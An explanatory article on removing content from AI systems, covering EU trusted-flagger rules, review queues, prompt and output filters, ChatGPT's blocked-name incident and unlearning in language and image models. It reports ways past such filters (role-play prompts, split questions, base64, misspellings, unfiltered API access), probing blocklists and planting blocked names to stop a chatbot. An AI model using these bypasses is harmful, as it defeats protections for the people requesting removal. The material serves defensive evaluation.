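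*EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on November 6, 2026, ranging from child protection hotlines to private anti-piracy firms. An EU proposal would let the border agency Frontex seek this status and also ask national authorities to order removals. A coalition of 28 rights groups objects, arguing that platforms would treat Frontex's notices as orders. The Commission's own non-binding draft guidelines advise against giving the status to authorities that can order removals.

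Article 22 requires online platforms, including X, to give priority to trusted flaggers' notices. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services, but as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A trusted flagger therefore has no obvious right to priority when it complains about ChatGPT's answers. An operator could offer priority voluntarily, which would probably help with sexual images. AI Forensics passed Grok images of suspected minors to Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, instead of relying on an ordinary user's report.

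### Bulk filers and individuals

More than twenty of the trusted flaggers on the Commission's list specialise at least partly in intellectual property. Large rightsholders would have an advantage even without trusted flagger status, because they can automate their requests and learn what reviewers want, while individuals often struggle with the form. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes long and burdensome reporting procedures on platforms and accuses the companies of designing them to discourage users.

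Ranking by harm per hour of work can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a music publisher files 5,000 lyric requests at once. A program does most of the checking, so each request takes only three minutes of a reviewer's time. If each lyric does 2 units of harm an hour, each request has a rank value of 40. Ten individuals a day also complain about false claims. Each claim does 10 units of harm an hour and takes an hour of work, so each complaint has a rank value of 10. The operator has five reviewers, who together work 40 hours a day. The publisher's requests take 250 hours, and all of them are handled before any individual's complaint.

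| Arrangement | Individuals' requests | Publisher's requests all done after | Unused reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | Wait until the publisher's are done, more than six days for the earliest | 6.25 days | None |
| Separate queues, half the staff each | Done the same day | 12.5 days | 10 hours a day |
| Quota: half the time reserved for individuals, unused hours released | Done the same day | 8.3 days | None |

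The publisher can defend the single ranking. On these numbers, the quota causes the songwriters 250,000 more units of harm and spares the individuals only 62,500. A bulk filer may also represent thousands of people who could not easily file for themselves, as a collecting society does, and it seems odd to penalise them for filing through one representative.

But the result depends heavily on the estimate of 2 units of harm per lyric. If the true figure is below 0.5, the individuals should go first even in a single ranking. A low figure is defensible for a song whose words are on dozens of websites and whose owner can claim damages. Any error in the figure is also multiplied by 5,000, while the man with the invented prison term has no comparable way to influence the queue. This is a good reason to use a quota. A quota also wastes less time than fixed separate queues, and in the example it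 delays the publisher by about two days.

Separate queues make more sense when the work differs. Lykouris and Weng found that keeping a queue for every type of post is wasteful, and that pooling posts with similar reviewing times works better. For an operator, this would mean one queue for text that a program can match and another for claims about people, whoever files them. The 5,000 lyrics might then become a single job. An engineer would load the catalogue into a filter, and a reviewer would check a sample.

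A quota also needs protection against abuse. A publisher could open a hundred accounts to look like a hundred individuals. Law firms and reputation agencies already file many of Google's delisting requests for private clients. The operator could ask representatives to name their clients, and reserve the protected hours for people who have only one or two open requests, whether they file them directly or through an agency.

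## Blocking prompts and outputs

An operator that blocks content must choose whether to filter prompts, answers or both. There is nothing objectionable in asking who the man with the invented prison term is, so a filter that checks only prompts must either refuse every question about him or let the false claim through. A filter on answers can look for the claim itself. For the nerve agent instructions, filtering prompts also helps, because it can stop the request before the model writes an answer.

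### From exact strings to written rules

The simplest filters look for an exact string of characters, so a misspelling is enough to get past them. Microsoft lets companies that use OpenAI's models through its cloud service block lists of up to 10,000 terms each in the models' answers. Google Cloud's documentation page *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* lists "forbidden terms" and possible copyright violations among the reasons a model may stop generating.

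Blocking lyrics requires a filter that compares longer passages and matches them despite small differences. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, introduced that year, for users of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. For a related feature that shows users where matching code comes from, GitHub compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on its site. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match. Microsoft offers a filter for known lyrics, articles and recipes.

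Some filters act while the model is writing. MemFree, a research method, checks each token before adding it to the answer. If the token would complete a sequence on the blocklist, MemFree takes the next most probable token and checks again, so the user gets an altered answer instead of a refusal. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, found that the altered text tends to contain a misspelling or an extra space, which avoids an exact match with the blocklist even though the passage is still copied.

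To catch paraphrases, a filter has to compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The most elaborate filters also use a language model to check the prompt against written rules. This takes more computing time but can distinguish cases that embedding similarity alone does not.

### Comparing prompts with stored requests

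Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, describe a filter that works by embedding similarity. Before the chatbot goes into service, the operator trains a small embedding model of about 109 million weights. Bae and colleagues started from 6,000 questions in a public collection. For each one, a language model wrote a paraphrase and also lookalikes, which use similar wording but have a different answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the embeddings of two questions (one minus their cosine similarity), and let $y$ be 1 for a paraphrase and 0 for a lookalike. Training reduces the average of

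$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,y\,d^2 + (1-y)\max(0,\;0.5-d)^2\right].$$

This is smallest for a paraphrase when the two embeddings point the same way, and it is zero for a lookalike when the distance is at least 0.5.

When a removal request arrives, the operator embeds the question it concerns and stores the embedding. Adding the requests of three people took 0.04 seconds, while methods that change the weights took about three to five and a half minutes.

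From then on, the filter embeds every prompt $p$ and finds the most similar stored request. With $U$ for the embedding model and $f_1,\dots,f_N$ for the requests, it refuses if

$$\max_i \cos\big(U(p),\,U(f_i)\big) \ge \delta.$$

Bae and colleagues set the threshold $\delta$ to 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the test. Below the threshold, the model answers as usual, after a delay of about 0.01 seconds.

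In one test, the filter blocked 20 of the invented authors whose biographies the model had learned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.51 to 0.04 for the blocked authors, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for the others. Across four benchmarks, 90% of the filter's refusals were correct, and it caught 93% of the prompts it should have refused. When Bae and colleagues trained with unrelated questions instead of the lookalikes, only 58% of refusals were correct, compared with 78% for the embedding model before any of this training.

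The filter still sometimes blocks questions it should allow because they resemble blocked ones. For example, one blocked question asked which EU countries have big oil reserves, and the filter wrongly blocked a question about which EU countries produce a lot of wine. On neighbouring questions of this kind, the chatbot's score fell from 0.70 to 0.59.

Attackers are a bigger problem. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter caught 78% of prompts that told the chatbot to play a role, but only 41% of those that split the forbidden question into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96% and just over 65%, but presumably also caused more wrongful refusals. Prompts in base64, which encodes text as a jumble of letters and digits, got past the filter much more easily because the embedding model captures little of their meaning.

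### One rule for each cluster

Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, replace the stored questions with written rules. The operator collects requests over a period and embeds their example questions. A clustering program groups similar examples, and a language model writes one rule for each cluster from a few of its examples. A rule might cover requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents". The operator keeps each rule with its cluster's centroid (the average of the cluster's embeddings) and can delete the examples.

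A prompt then goes through up to two checks. If it is far from every centroid, the chatbot answers at once. If it is close to one, a language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules matches the prompt, and the chatbot refuses if the model finds a match.

Pan and Wang tested ICCU on two models with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It refused 93–97% of these and about 3% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection of ordinary exam questions. A simpler filter, which asked a language model two general questions about each prompt, refused 33–76% of the dangerous questions and 14.5–28.4% of the ordinary ones. On one of the models, ICCU's distance check alone refused 5% of the ordinary questions and its rules alone refused 27%, so the combination does better than either part.

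Even wrongly refusing 3% of harmless prompts is a lot for a busy chatbot. If one prompt in 10,000 were a request for dangerous material, then out of a million prompts ICCU would refuse about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and some 30,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. The real rate of wrong refusals would probably be lower, since everyday chat touches on biology, chemistry and computing less often than MMLU does. But it could be much higher in some languages. In a test on invented authors, ICCU wrongly refused 0.6% of harmless questions in English and 28% of the same questions in Chinese. Pan and Wang attribute this to the embeddings, which don't separate the blocked and harmless Chinese questions well enough.

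### Adding and deleting entries

Both filters leave the model's weights unchanged. CURaTE refuses any prompt that is close enough to at least one stored request, so a new request can only add to the set of refused prompts. It can't weaken earlier removals, and the order in which requests arrive doesn't matter. Weight edits don't guarantee either property, because each edit changes the model that the next one starts from.

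Deleting an entry reverses the removal exactly, unless another entry covers the same prompts. If the songwriter and her publisher each have an entry for the same lyric, deleting one leaves the lyric blocked. The removal record therefore has to link every entry to its request.

ICCU's rules are as easy to delete, but the rules for one request can affect how the system handles others. Pan and Wang use a single cut-off distance for the whole system and set it by the request whose examples are most spread out, so one loosely defined request sends more prompts to the rule check for everybody. To undo that request completely, the operator must delete its rules and restore the earlier cut-off, which it can do only if it has kept the distance for each request. New rules can also displace an old one, because the language model receives only the nearest three. Pan and Wang call the system free of interference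 between requests, and their longest test found little. They added 20 requests one after another, ending with 400 rules, and the refusal rate for each earlier request changed by at most two percentage points.

CURaTE's guarantee also depends on the filter comparing each prompt with every entry, which took 0.6 seconds with a million entries. An approximate search cut this to about 0.1 seconds but found only about 79% of the ten nearest entries, and any entry it misses can't block anything. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well forgetting works with thousands or millions of requests.

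### How wrongful refusals add up

Old removals can stay intact while ordinary users lose more and more answers. Suppose that each of $N$ entries wrongly matches an unrelated prompt with probability $p$, and that these errors are independent. The formula for repeated test attempts then also gives the chance of a wrongful refusal:

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Entries | One error in a million per entry | One error in ten million per entry |
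|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

If each entry wrongly blocks one harmless prompt in a million, a list of 100,000 entries would block nearly one harmless prompt in ten. An operator can measure this rate without knowing $p$ by running a few thousand ordinary prompts through the whole list and counting how many are blocked.

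Assuming independent errors gives close to the worst case. No matter how the errors are related, the chance of a wrongful refusal is between $p$, if all entries err on the same prompts, and $Np$, which is 10% for 100,000 entries at one in a million. Real errors overlap a good deal. In Pan and Wang's long test, ICCU refused 2% of harmless questions after one request and 5% after 20, whereas independent errors at 2% per request would have produced 33%. Wrongful refusals therefore grew much more slowly than the formula predicts, at least on this small scale.

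Overlap also concentrates wrong refusals on certain prompts. Suppose a tenth of all prompts concern private people, each entry wrongly matches such a prompt once in 100,000 times, and no entry ever matches anything else. Each entry's average error rate across all prompts is still one in a million. With 100,000 entries, the filter would wrongly refuse about 6% of all prompts, compared with 9.5% without this overlap, but it would refuse 63% of the prompts about private people, which an operator that only watches the average would miss.

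With a shared name, chance hardly comes into it, because an exact block catches every namesake every time.

### The name ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat whenever it had to write "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that this happened even when people asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, and found the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the failures to a hard-coded filter on the chatbot's output and listed three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

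OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer by early December. It confirmed that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, but declined to discuss the circumstances, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a republished *New York Times* report. OpenAI did not identify which David Mayer the tool had flagged, if its records referred to a particular one. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who had died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the professor's name as an alias, and for years the professor had struggled with frozen payments and thwarted travel plans. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block.

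The other names have plausible explanations but no official ones. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the wrongdoing, and he threatened to sue. The chatbot had also made up a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, who complained of being "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised". Zittrain said he had never asked for a block. In *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, Techdirt suspected that OpenAI had answered one deletion request by blocklisting the name, but said that Ars Technica didn't really know the causes either. It considered hard-coded names cheap protection against legal threats, but hardly scalable.

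Such a crude block affects more than the person it protects. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have ChatGPT sort the class list. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner might keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

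### Copies, facts and speed

Filters are an alternative to methods that change the weights. Wei and colleagues made the first comparison of the two for copyright removal, using a benchmark called CoTaEval. They consider a method good if it stops a model from reciting an article but still lets it state the article's facts, which copyright does not protect.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion weights on news articles to make it memorise them. They then gave it the beginning of each article and measured in eight ways how similar its continuation was to the original. The win rate in the table is the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on one example and one of these measures. The fact score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model still answers factual questions about the blocked articles.

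| Method | Win rate against copying | Fact score | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5, but 5.7 when active | 0.53 |
| Four kinds of unlearning | 30.3–66.2% | 16.9–28.3 | 1.00, after extra training |

A system prompt is an instruction that the operator places before every conversation, in this case not to reproduce copyrighted text. R-CAD looks up the blocked passage and lowers the probability of the words that the passage makes more likely. It is slow because it requires a second run of the model. R-CAD preserves the facts while it is inactive, but removes most of them when it finds the blocked article.

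No method did well on everything. Three of the four kinds of unlearning prevented copying best, but even the least damaging of the four lowered the fact score by about 30%. The system prompt looks like the best tradeoff here, though its success varied with the model. When Wei and colleagues supplied the articles along with the prompt, as a web search would, the system prompt's win rate was 59% on the small model but only 28% on one with 70 billion weights, where MemFree reached 63%. Win rates only compare methods, and some long copies still got through with both of these.

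Later tests favour filters more clearly. Pan and Wang found that, on one of their two models, ICCU kept accuracy on ordinary exam questions at 73%, against 75% for the untouched model and 62% for the best of five methods that change weights. *CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a filter with eleven other methods. The filter uses two small helper models, one of them trained to behave differently on the removed material. If the two disagree strongly about a prompt, the helper without that training answers it in place of the main model. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell to 25.7%, about the same as guessing. However, the operator has to train a helper on the removed material, so adding a request takes longer than storing an embedding.

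The filters' designers ran all of these later tests, none of which included CoTaEval's check on the facts in a blocked text. How well CURaTE or ICCU would do on that check probably depends on the examples the operator supplies. An entry made from requests to recite the lyric should still allow questions about the song, but one made from questions about its content would block those too.

### What a filter leaves exposed

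Pan and Wang acknowledge that the blocked knowledge stays in the weights, so the model can still produce the answer if a prompt gets past the filter.

Some prompts bypass the filter. Ars Technica found that the names which broke ChatGPT worked normally in OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own services. Xie and colleagues' method doesn't address this problem, because they assume that all access to the model goes through their filter. A text filter also won't help the woman with the faked sexual pictures if someone uploads her photograph without typing her name, so an image generator needs a separate check on pictures.

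Like the removal records, the blocklist is a sensitive database. It collects in one place what people most wanted removed, so stealing the list would be an easier way to get that information than extracting it from the model.

Storing embeddings instead of text helps only partly. Anyone who has the embeddings and the embedding model can embed a guess, such as a name followed by "went to prison", and check whether an entry lies close to it. Pan and Wang argue that nobody can recover the original examples from ICCU's centroids and rules. But the centroid of a cluster with one example is that example's embedding, and a readable rule about one person may have to name the person. Discarding the examples also creates a problem if the operator switches to a new embedding model, because it needs the text to embed every request again.

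Outsiders can work out blocklist entries without stealing anything. Users on Reddit and other social media tried different names to find the ones that made ChatGPT return an error, and five threads about David Mayer appeared in a conspiracy forum. A conspicuous error message can encourage this kind of probing. CURaTE and ICCU can instead reply "I don't know", which hides the entry better but makes an appeal less likely.

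## Why repeated edits to the weights interfere

A filter such as CURaTE avoids interference between requests, but an operator may still have to edit the weights, for instance if a court rules that a lyric stored in them is an illegal copy. How badly repeated edits interfere depends partly on how each edit works.

### Removing a text from a language model

The simplest way to remove a text is to run training backwards on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ continues the prompt $x$ with the text $y$. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give the loss, which is the quantity that the training program tries to make small, as

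$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forget set. If $x$ is the title of the song and $y$ is its lyric, each training step makes the lyric less probable. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the loss that ordinary training reduces. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the formula has no stopping point. Continued training soon damages the model's predictions on text unrelated to the song.

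Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the lyric as an example of a bad answer and pushes less hard as the model moves away from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log(1+\rho^{\beta})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the lyric's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the push weakens. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, the push falls to about 2% of its initial strength once the lyric is 100 times less probable than in the original model. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the text.

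In practice, developers add a second term for the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The retain term grows when the model gets worse on the retain set or when its answers there move further from the original model's. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to removing the lyric. If $\lambda$ is too small, the edit damages other material, and if it is too large, the model can still produce the lyric.

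Di Gennaro and colleagues object that these forget losses specify what should become less probable, but not what the model should write instead. Their own method compares each token of the lyric with the model's most probable alternatives, and stops training once few of the lyric's tokens are still more probable than those alternatives. This also limits exact copying. If, for a given prompt, the model gives the correct next token a probability of at most 0.5 at 45 of the 50 positions in a passage, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is at most $0.5^{45}$, or about one in 35 trillion. However, the limit holds only for that prompt and that checkpoint, and the next edit can raise the probabilities again.

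### Redirecting a name in an image model

Stable Diffusion and similar image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for removing a concept from such a model into three groups. The first group, which has the simplest mathematics, redirects the concept to a replacement. The second steers the model away from its original behaviour, and the third weakens the internal signals that the concept sets off.

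A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into an embedding $c$. At several points in the image model, a matrix of weights $W$ converts $c$ into another list of numbers, $Wc$, which carries the meaning of the token into the picture. If an edit makes the embedding for "Tom Cruise" produce the same output as the one for "person", the model draws a generic person. The edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$, and the operator finds $\Delta$ by minimising

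$$\|(W+\Delta)C_1-WC_*\|^2+\|\Delta C_0\|^2.$$

The columns of $C_1$ are the embeddings of the names to remove, those of $C_*$ are the embeddings of their replacements, and those of $C_0$ are the embeddings of the retain set. The first term is small when the edited model treats each name like its replacement. The second is small when the edit barely changes the output for the retain set. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the solution without training. Two methods of this kind, UCE and SPEED, edit a model in seconds. SPEED also restricts $\Delta$ to changes that have almost no effect on the retain set.

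The formula protects only what the operator put in the retain set. Cheng and colleagues show that this is a problem even for a single removal. They used a fine-tuning method called SalUn to remove Van Gogh's style, then trained the model again on 20 kinds of object, such as butterflies and sandwiches, to repair side effects. The model was still worse at other art styles, which were not on that list, and at pictures of an ordinary kitchen. An operator can't list everything its customers might ask for, so every edit is likely to cause some unintended change.

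### How the changes add up

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, work out what happens to an unprotected prompt after many such edits. They treat each target as a single token, in which case the edit has a simple form:

$$\Delta_i=a_i b_i^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so it can change the output only along a single direction, the output direction $a_i$. The vector $b_i$ is the edit's input sensitivity. Its dot product with a prompt's embedding $c$, $u_i=b_i^{\top}c$, measures how strongly the prompt activates edit $i$.

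After $N$ edits the output for the prompt has changed by the sum of all the pushes, $u_1a_1+\dots+u_Na_N$. The squared length of that sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_i u_ia_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i u_i^2\|a_i\|^2+\sum_{i\ne j}u_iu_j\,a_i^{\top}a_j.$$

If no edit targets the prompt, all of this change is unwanted. For a prompt that contains a removed name, Wu and colleagues subtract the effect of the edit meant for it. The first sum has $N$ terms, one for each edit, and the second has $N(N-1)$, one for each ordered pair of edits. The second sum therefore has 9,900 terms after 100 edits and 999,000 after 1,000.

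The pair terms do harm only if the edits push in similar directions. Suppose there are two edits, A and B, and outputs have two dimensions. For an unrelated prompt, edit A pushes the output by (1, 0). The table shows three possibilities for edit B.

| Edit B's push | Total push | Single terms | Pair terms | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Orthogonal: (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
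| Opposed: (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The gap between aligned and orthogonal pushes widens with more edits. If 100 edits each push by 0.1, the squared change is 1 when they are all orthogonal and 100 when they are all aligned. If the cosine between every two pushes is only 0.1, the pair terms add 9.9, for a total of 10.9. Two dimensions also allow only two orthogonal directions, so a third edit has to overlap with at least one of the others. A real model has far more dimensions, but a long enough series of edits would use up its orthogonal directions too.

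Opposed edits look harmless in the table because the prompt is unrelated to both. If the prompt were the name that edit A removed, edit B would cancel the removal.

### The shared replacement and overlapping directions

Wu and colleagues trace the accumulated change to two sources. One is the use of the same replacement for many removals. An operator that removes 100 celebrities by redirecting each of them to "person" makes 100 edits that may each slightly change the output for "person". These changes add up, and together they can affect every prompt whose embedding has something in common with that of "person". Later edits also degrade earlier removals, because the generic portrait that replaces Tom Cruise depends on weights that those edits keep changing.

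To separate this effect from the rest, they split the prompt's embedding into a part along the replacement's embedding $c_*$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$c=s\,c_*+c_\perp,\qquad u_i=s\,(b_i^{\top}c_*)+b_i^{\top}c_\perp.$$

The number $s$ measures how much of "person" the prompt contains. If $b_i^{\top}c_*=0$ for every edit, the part of the interference that acts through the replacement disappears for every prompt. The CEASE method therefore adds the constraint $\Delta_ic_*=0$ to the least-squares problem, so that no edit changes the output for "person".

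The other source of interference is overlap between the edits' output directions, measured by the products $a_i^{\top}a_j$ in the pair terms. CEASE adds all past edits into one matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the output directions in which that matrix has the largest effect. When the past edits already affect the new target substantially, CEASE removes those directions from the new edit before applying it. Keeping only the sum saves memory, but opposing edits can cancel in the sum, so CEASE may miss some directions.

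Both constraints limit how the new edit can change the weights, so one would expect CEASE to remove names less thoroughly than SPEED, the method it builds on.

### One hundred celebrities

To test this, Wu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another, while trying to keep 100 others. They generated pictures of both groups and used a separate model to identify the person in each picture. They also generated images for 1,000 everyday captions and compared them with the original model's images. The last column shows FID, which is 0 when the two sets of images are statistically the same. Concept Ablation is a fine-tuning method that also uses replacements.

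| Model | Removed celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 241.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 0% | 0% | 50.7 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

UCE scores 0% for removed celebrities only because the model can no longer draw anybody, and it produces black or noisy images for all kinds of prompts. CEASE does much better, and either of its constraints alone provides most of the gain. Protecting "person" alone raised recognition of the retained celebrities from SPEED's 54.4% to 65.2%, and avoiding past directions alone raised it to 63.7%. Results varied little across five random removal orders. Each removal takes about 13 seconds, about 2% longer than with SPEED.

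As expected, the trade-off is weaker removal. CEASE left 3.5% of the pictures of removed celebrities recognisable, compared with 0.3% for SPEED. In a similar test with objects and fictional characters, the figures were 11.8% for CEASE and 5.7% for SPEED.

CEASE does worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder. Removed celebrities remained recognisable in 34.2% of pictures with CEASE and 12.2% with SPEED. A removal that fails in a third of pictures would be little use to the woman whose face appears in sexual images. SPEED also kept slightly more of the retained celebrities recognisable, 72.0% against 69.6%. CEASE was better only at keeping images close to the original model's, so its advantage seems to depend a good deal on the model.

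Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022 and has only about a billion weights. Wu and colleagues leave newer designs and series of more than 100 edits to future work.

The formula is also a poor guide to which method does the least damage. By the end of the series, measured interference on everyday captions was slightly lower for UCE than for CEASE, but UCE's images were far worse. One likely reason is that UCE also changes a second group of matrices, which the measurement does not include. The derivation is best read as an account of how side effects accumulate in one part of the model.

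### One at a time or all together

The derivation suggests that removing many things in one calculation should do less damage than removing them in turn, because a joint solution can account for all the targets. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They removed 12 styles or 12 objects from a version of Stable Diffusion that reliably draws 60 art styles and 20 kinds of object. In sequential editing, they applied each removal to the model produced by the previous one. In batch editing, they returned to the original model at every new request and removed everything requested so far.

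Sequential and batch editing both kept the removed concepts out of the pictures. But after a handful of sequential edits, the model was losing styles and objects that nobody had asked to remove, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful images. Batch editing preserved much more. The same collapse under sequential editing occurred after only six removals when the concepts were celebrities, and also occurred in the larger model SDXL.

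To test whether sequential editing moves the weights further simply because it involves more training, Lee and colleagues stopped both procedures as soon as they had removed 99% of the target. By the sixth concept, each had used 2,100 training steps, but the sequential model's weights had still moved much further from the original.

Batch editing takes many steps when requests keep arriving, because every new request means removing all the old concepts again. In the same experiment, batch runs for one to six concepts took 300, 400, 800, 700, 1,300 and 2,100 steps, respectively. An operator that reran the batch at each request would need 5,600 steps for six requests, against 2,100 for sequential editing. It could avoid most of those steps by using a filter to block newly requested concepts and running a batch only from time to time.

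Lee and colleagues also found independent evidence that the shared replacement matters. When they redirected different concepts to the same replacement, the weight changes were highly correlated and depended more on the replacement than on the removed concept. They used fine-tuning, so the effect isn't limited to methods that solve a least-squares problem.

It is less clear what an operator should do about it. CEASE keeps the shared replacement and protects it. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) introduces LACU, which instead chooses a new replacement for every prompt. To remove "apple", LACU replaces a sliced apple on a cutting board with a sliced red fruit, and the Apple logo on a laptop with the logo of a tech company. It picks the candidate that the image model already treats most like the original prompt, so that the edit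 can be small. After ten removals, a model edited with the full method could still draw 74% of the related concepts it should have kept, compared with 41% for a version with fixed replacements.

Choosing a new replacement for each request also solves a practical problem. If an operator has redirected apples to oranges and then receives a request to remove oranges, a fixed replacement no longer works. But Lee and colleagues warn that using different replacements may spread the changes over more of the model. Neither CEASE nor LACU has been evaluated on the other's tests. LACU is much slower, taking about an hour per removal on three data-centre chips.

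### Three kinds of failure

Interference can bring back content removed earlier, destroy content close to it, or make the model worse at everything. A method may avoid one of these failures but not another. George and colleagues scored removed, related and unrelated concepts separately. They removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, bananas and Van Gogh's style, and averaged the results over five removal orders. Each cell in the table gives the score after one removal and after ten. ESD-x is a fine-tuning method that steers the model away from a concept, and DUGE is a method for sequential removal.

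| Method | Removed concepts absent | Related concepts still drawn | Unrelated concepts still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 99% → 96% | 55% → 9% | 77% → 8% |
| Concept Ablation | 95% → 90% | 73% → 34% | 84% → 34% |
| DUGE | 96% → 74% | 70% → 62% | 85% → 73% |
| LACU | 99% → 90% | 84% → 72% | 89% → 87% |

ESD-x has an excellent score in the first column, but a broken model could score well there too, because it would also fail to draw removed concepts such as Pikachu. DUGE preserves other concepts far better, but the removed ones still appear in about a quarter of the tests. We can't tell from these averages whether a removal failed from the start or worked at first and was later undone.

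Other work shows that later removals can undo earlier ones. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) describes a diffusion model that could not reproduce some training images immediately after their deletion, but could do so again after later deletions. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, report the same problem in classifiers. Later removals shift the boundaries between classes, which can put forgotten examples back on the side where the model recognises them.

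A small shift in the weights may be enough to undo an earlier removal. Lee and colleagues blended the weights of the original and the edited model in different proportions. For many concepts, the pictures hardly changed over a wide range of blends, and then the concept vanished abruptly. A removal that had only just crossed this threshold could presumably be reversed just as abruptly. The songwriter might get a confirmation in March, based on an honest test, and find the lyric back in September because of an edit made for someone else. The operator could not tell from that later request that her song needed checking.

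Damage to neighbouring material follows from how the matrices work. For a matrix $A$ and the embeddings $c$ and $c'$ of two concepts,

$$\|Ac-Ac'\|\le\|A\|\,\|c-c'\|,$$

so similar inputs give similar outputs, and an edit that moves one concept tends to move its neighbours too. When Lee and colleagues removed the style "Abstractionism", the styles with the most similar embeddings lost the most. Removing the part of each update that would affect similar concepts gave the best protection for related styles and objects in their main tests.

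A test of general quality can easily miss this damage. In the celebrity experiment, the model edited with Concept Ablation produced everyday images almost as close to the original model's as CEASE did, but it could not draw any of the retained celebrities recognisably. Similarly, when George and colleagues limited the changes to the weights but did not train the model on neighbouring concepts, it could still draw 78% of unrelated concepts after ten removals, but only 39% of related ones. For the nerve agent request, the neighbouring concepts would be ordinary chemistry, and students would notice the loss long before it showed up in a broad benchmark.

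Language models can lose knowledge they should keep within four removals. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied SimNPO to four successive requests about news articles. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. The paper's addition, which separates the forget set from other material inside the model, nearly stopped this loss, with scores of 0.423 and 0.410. But forgetting got worse, with its score falling from 0.839 to 0.604. With a weaker setting of the same method, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.473 to 0.061. A good result after one removal therefore doesn't show that a method can handle several.

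### Inserted facts and removed material

Some of the most detailed evidence about interference comes from corrections. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made series of corrections to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The editing method MEND scored 100% on a single correction to the model BLIP2-OPT, but after 100 corrections, the model gave the right answer for only 1% of them.

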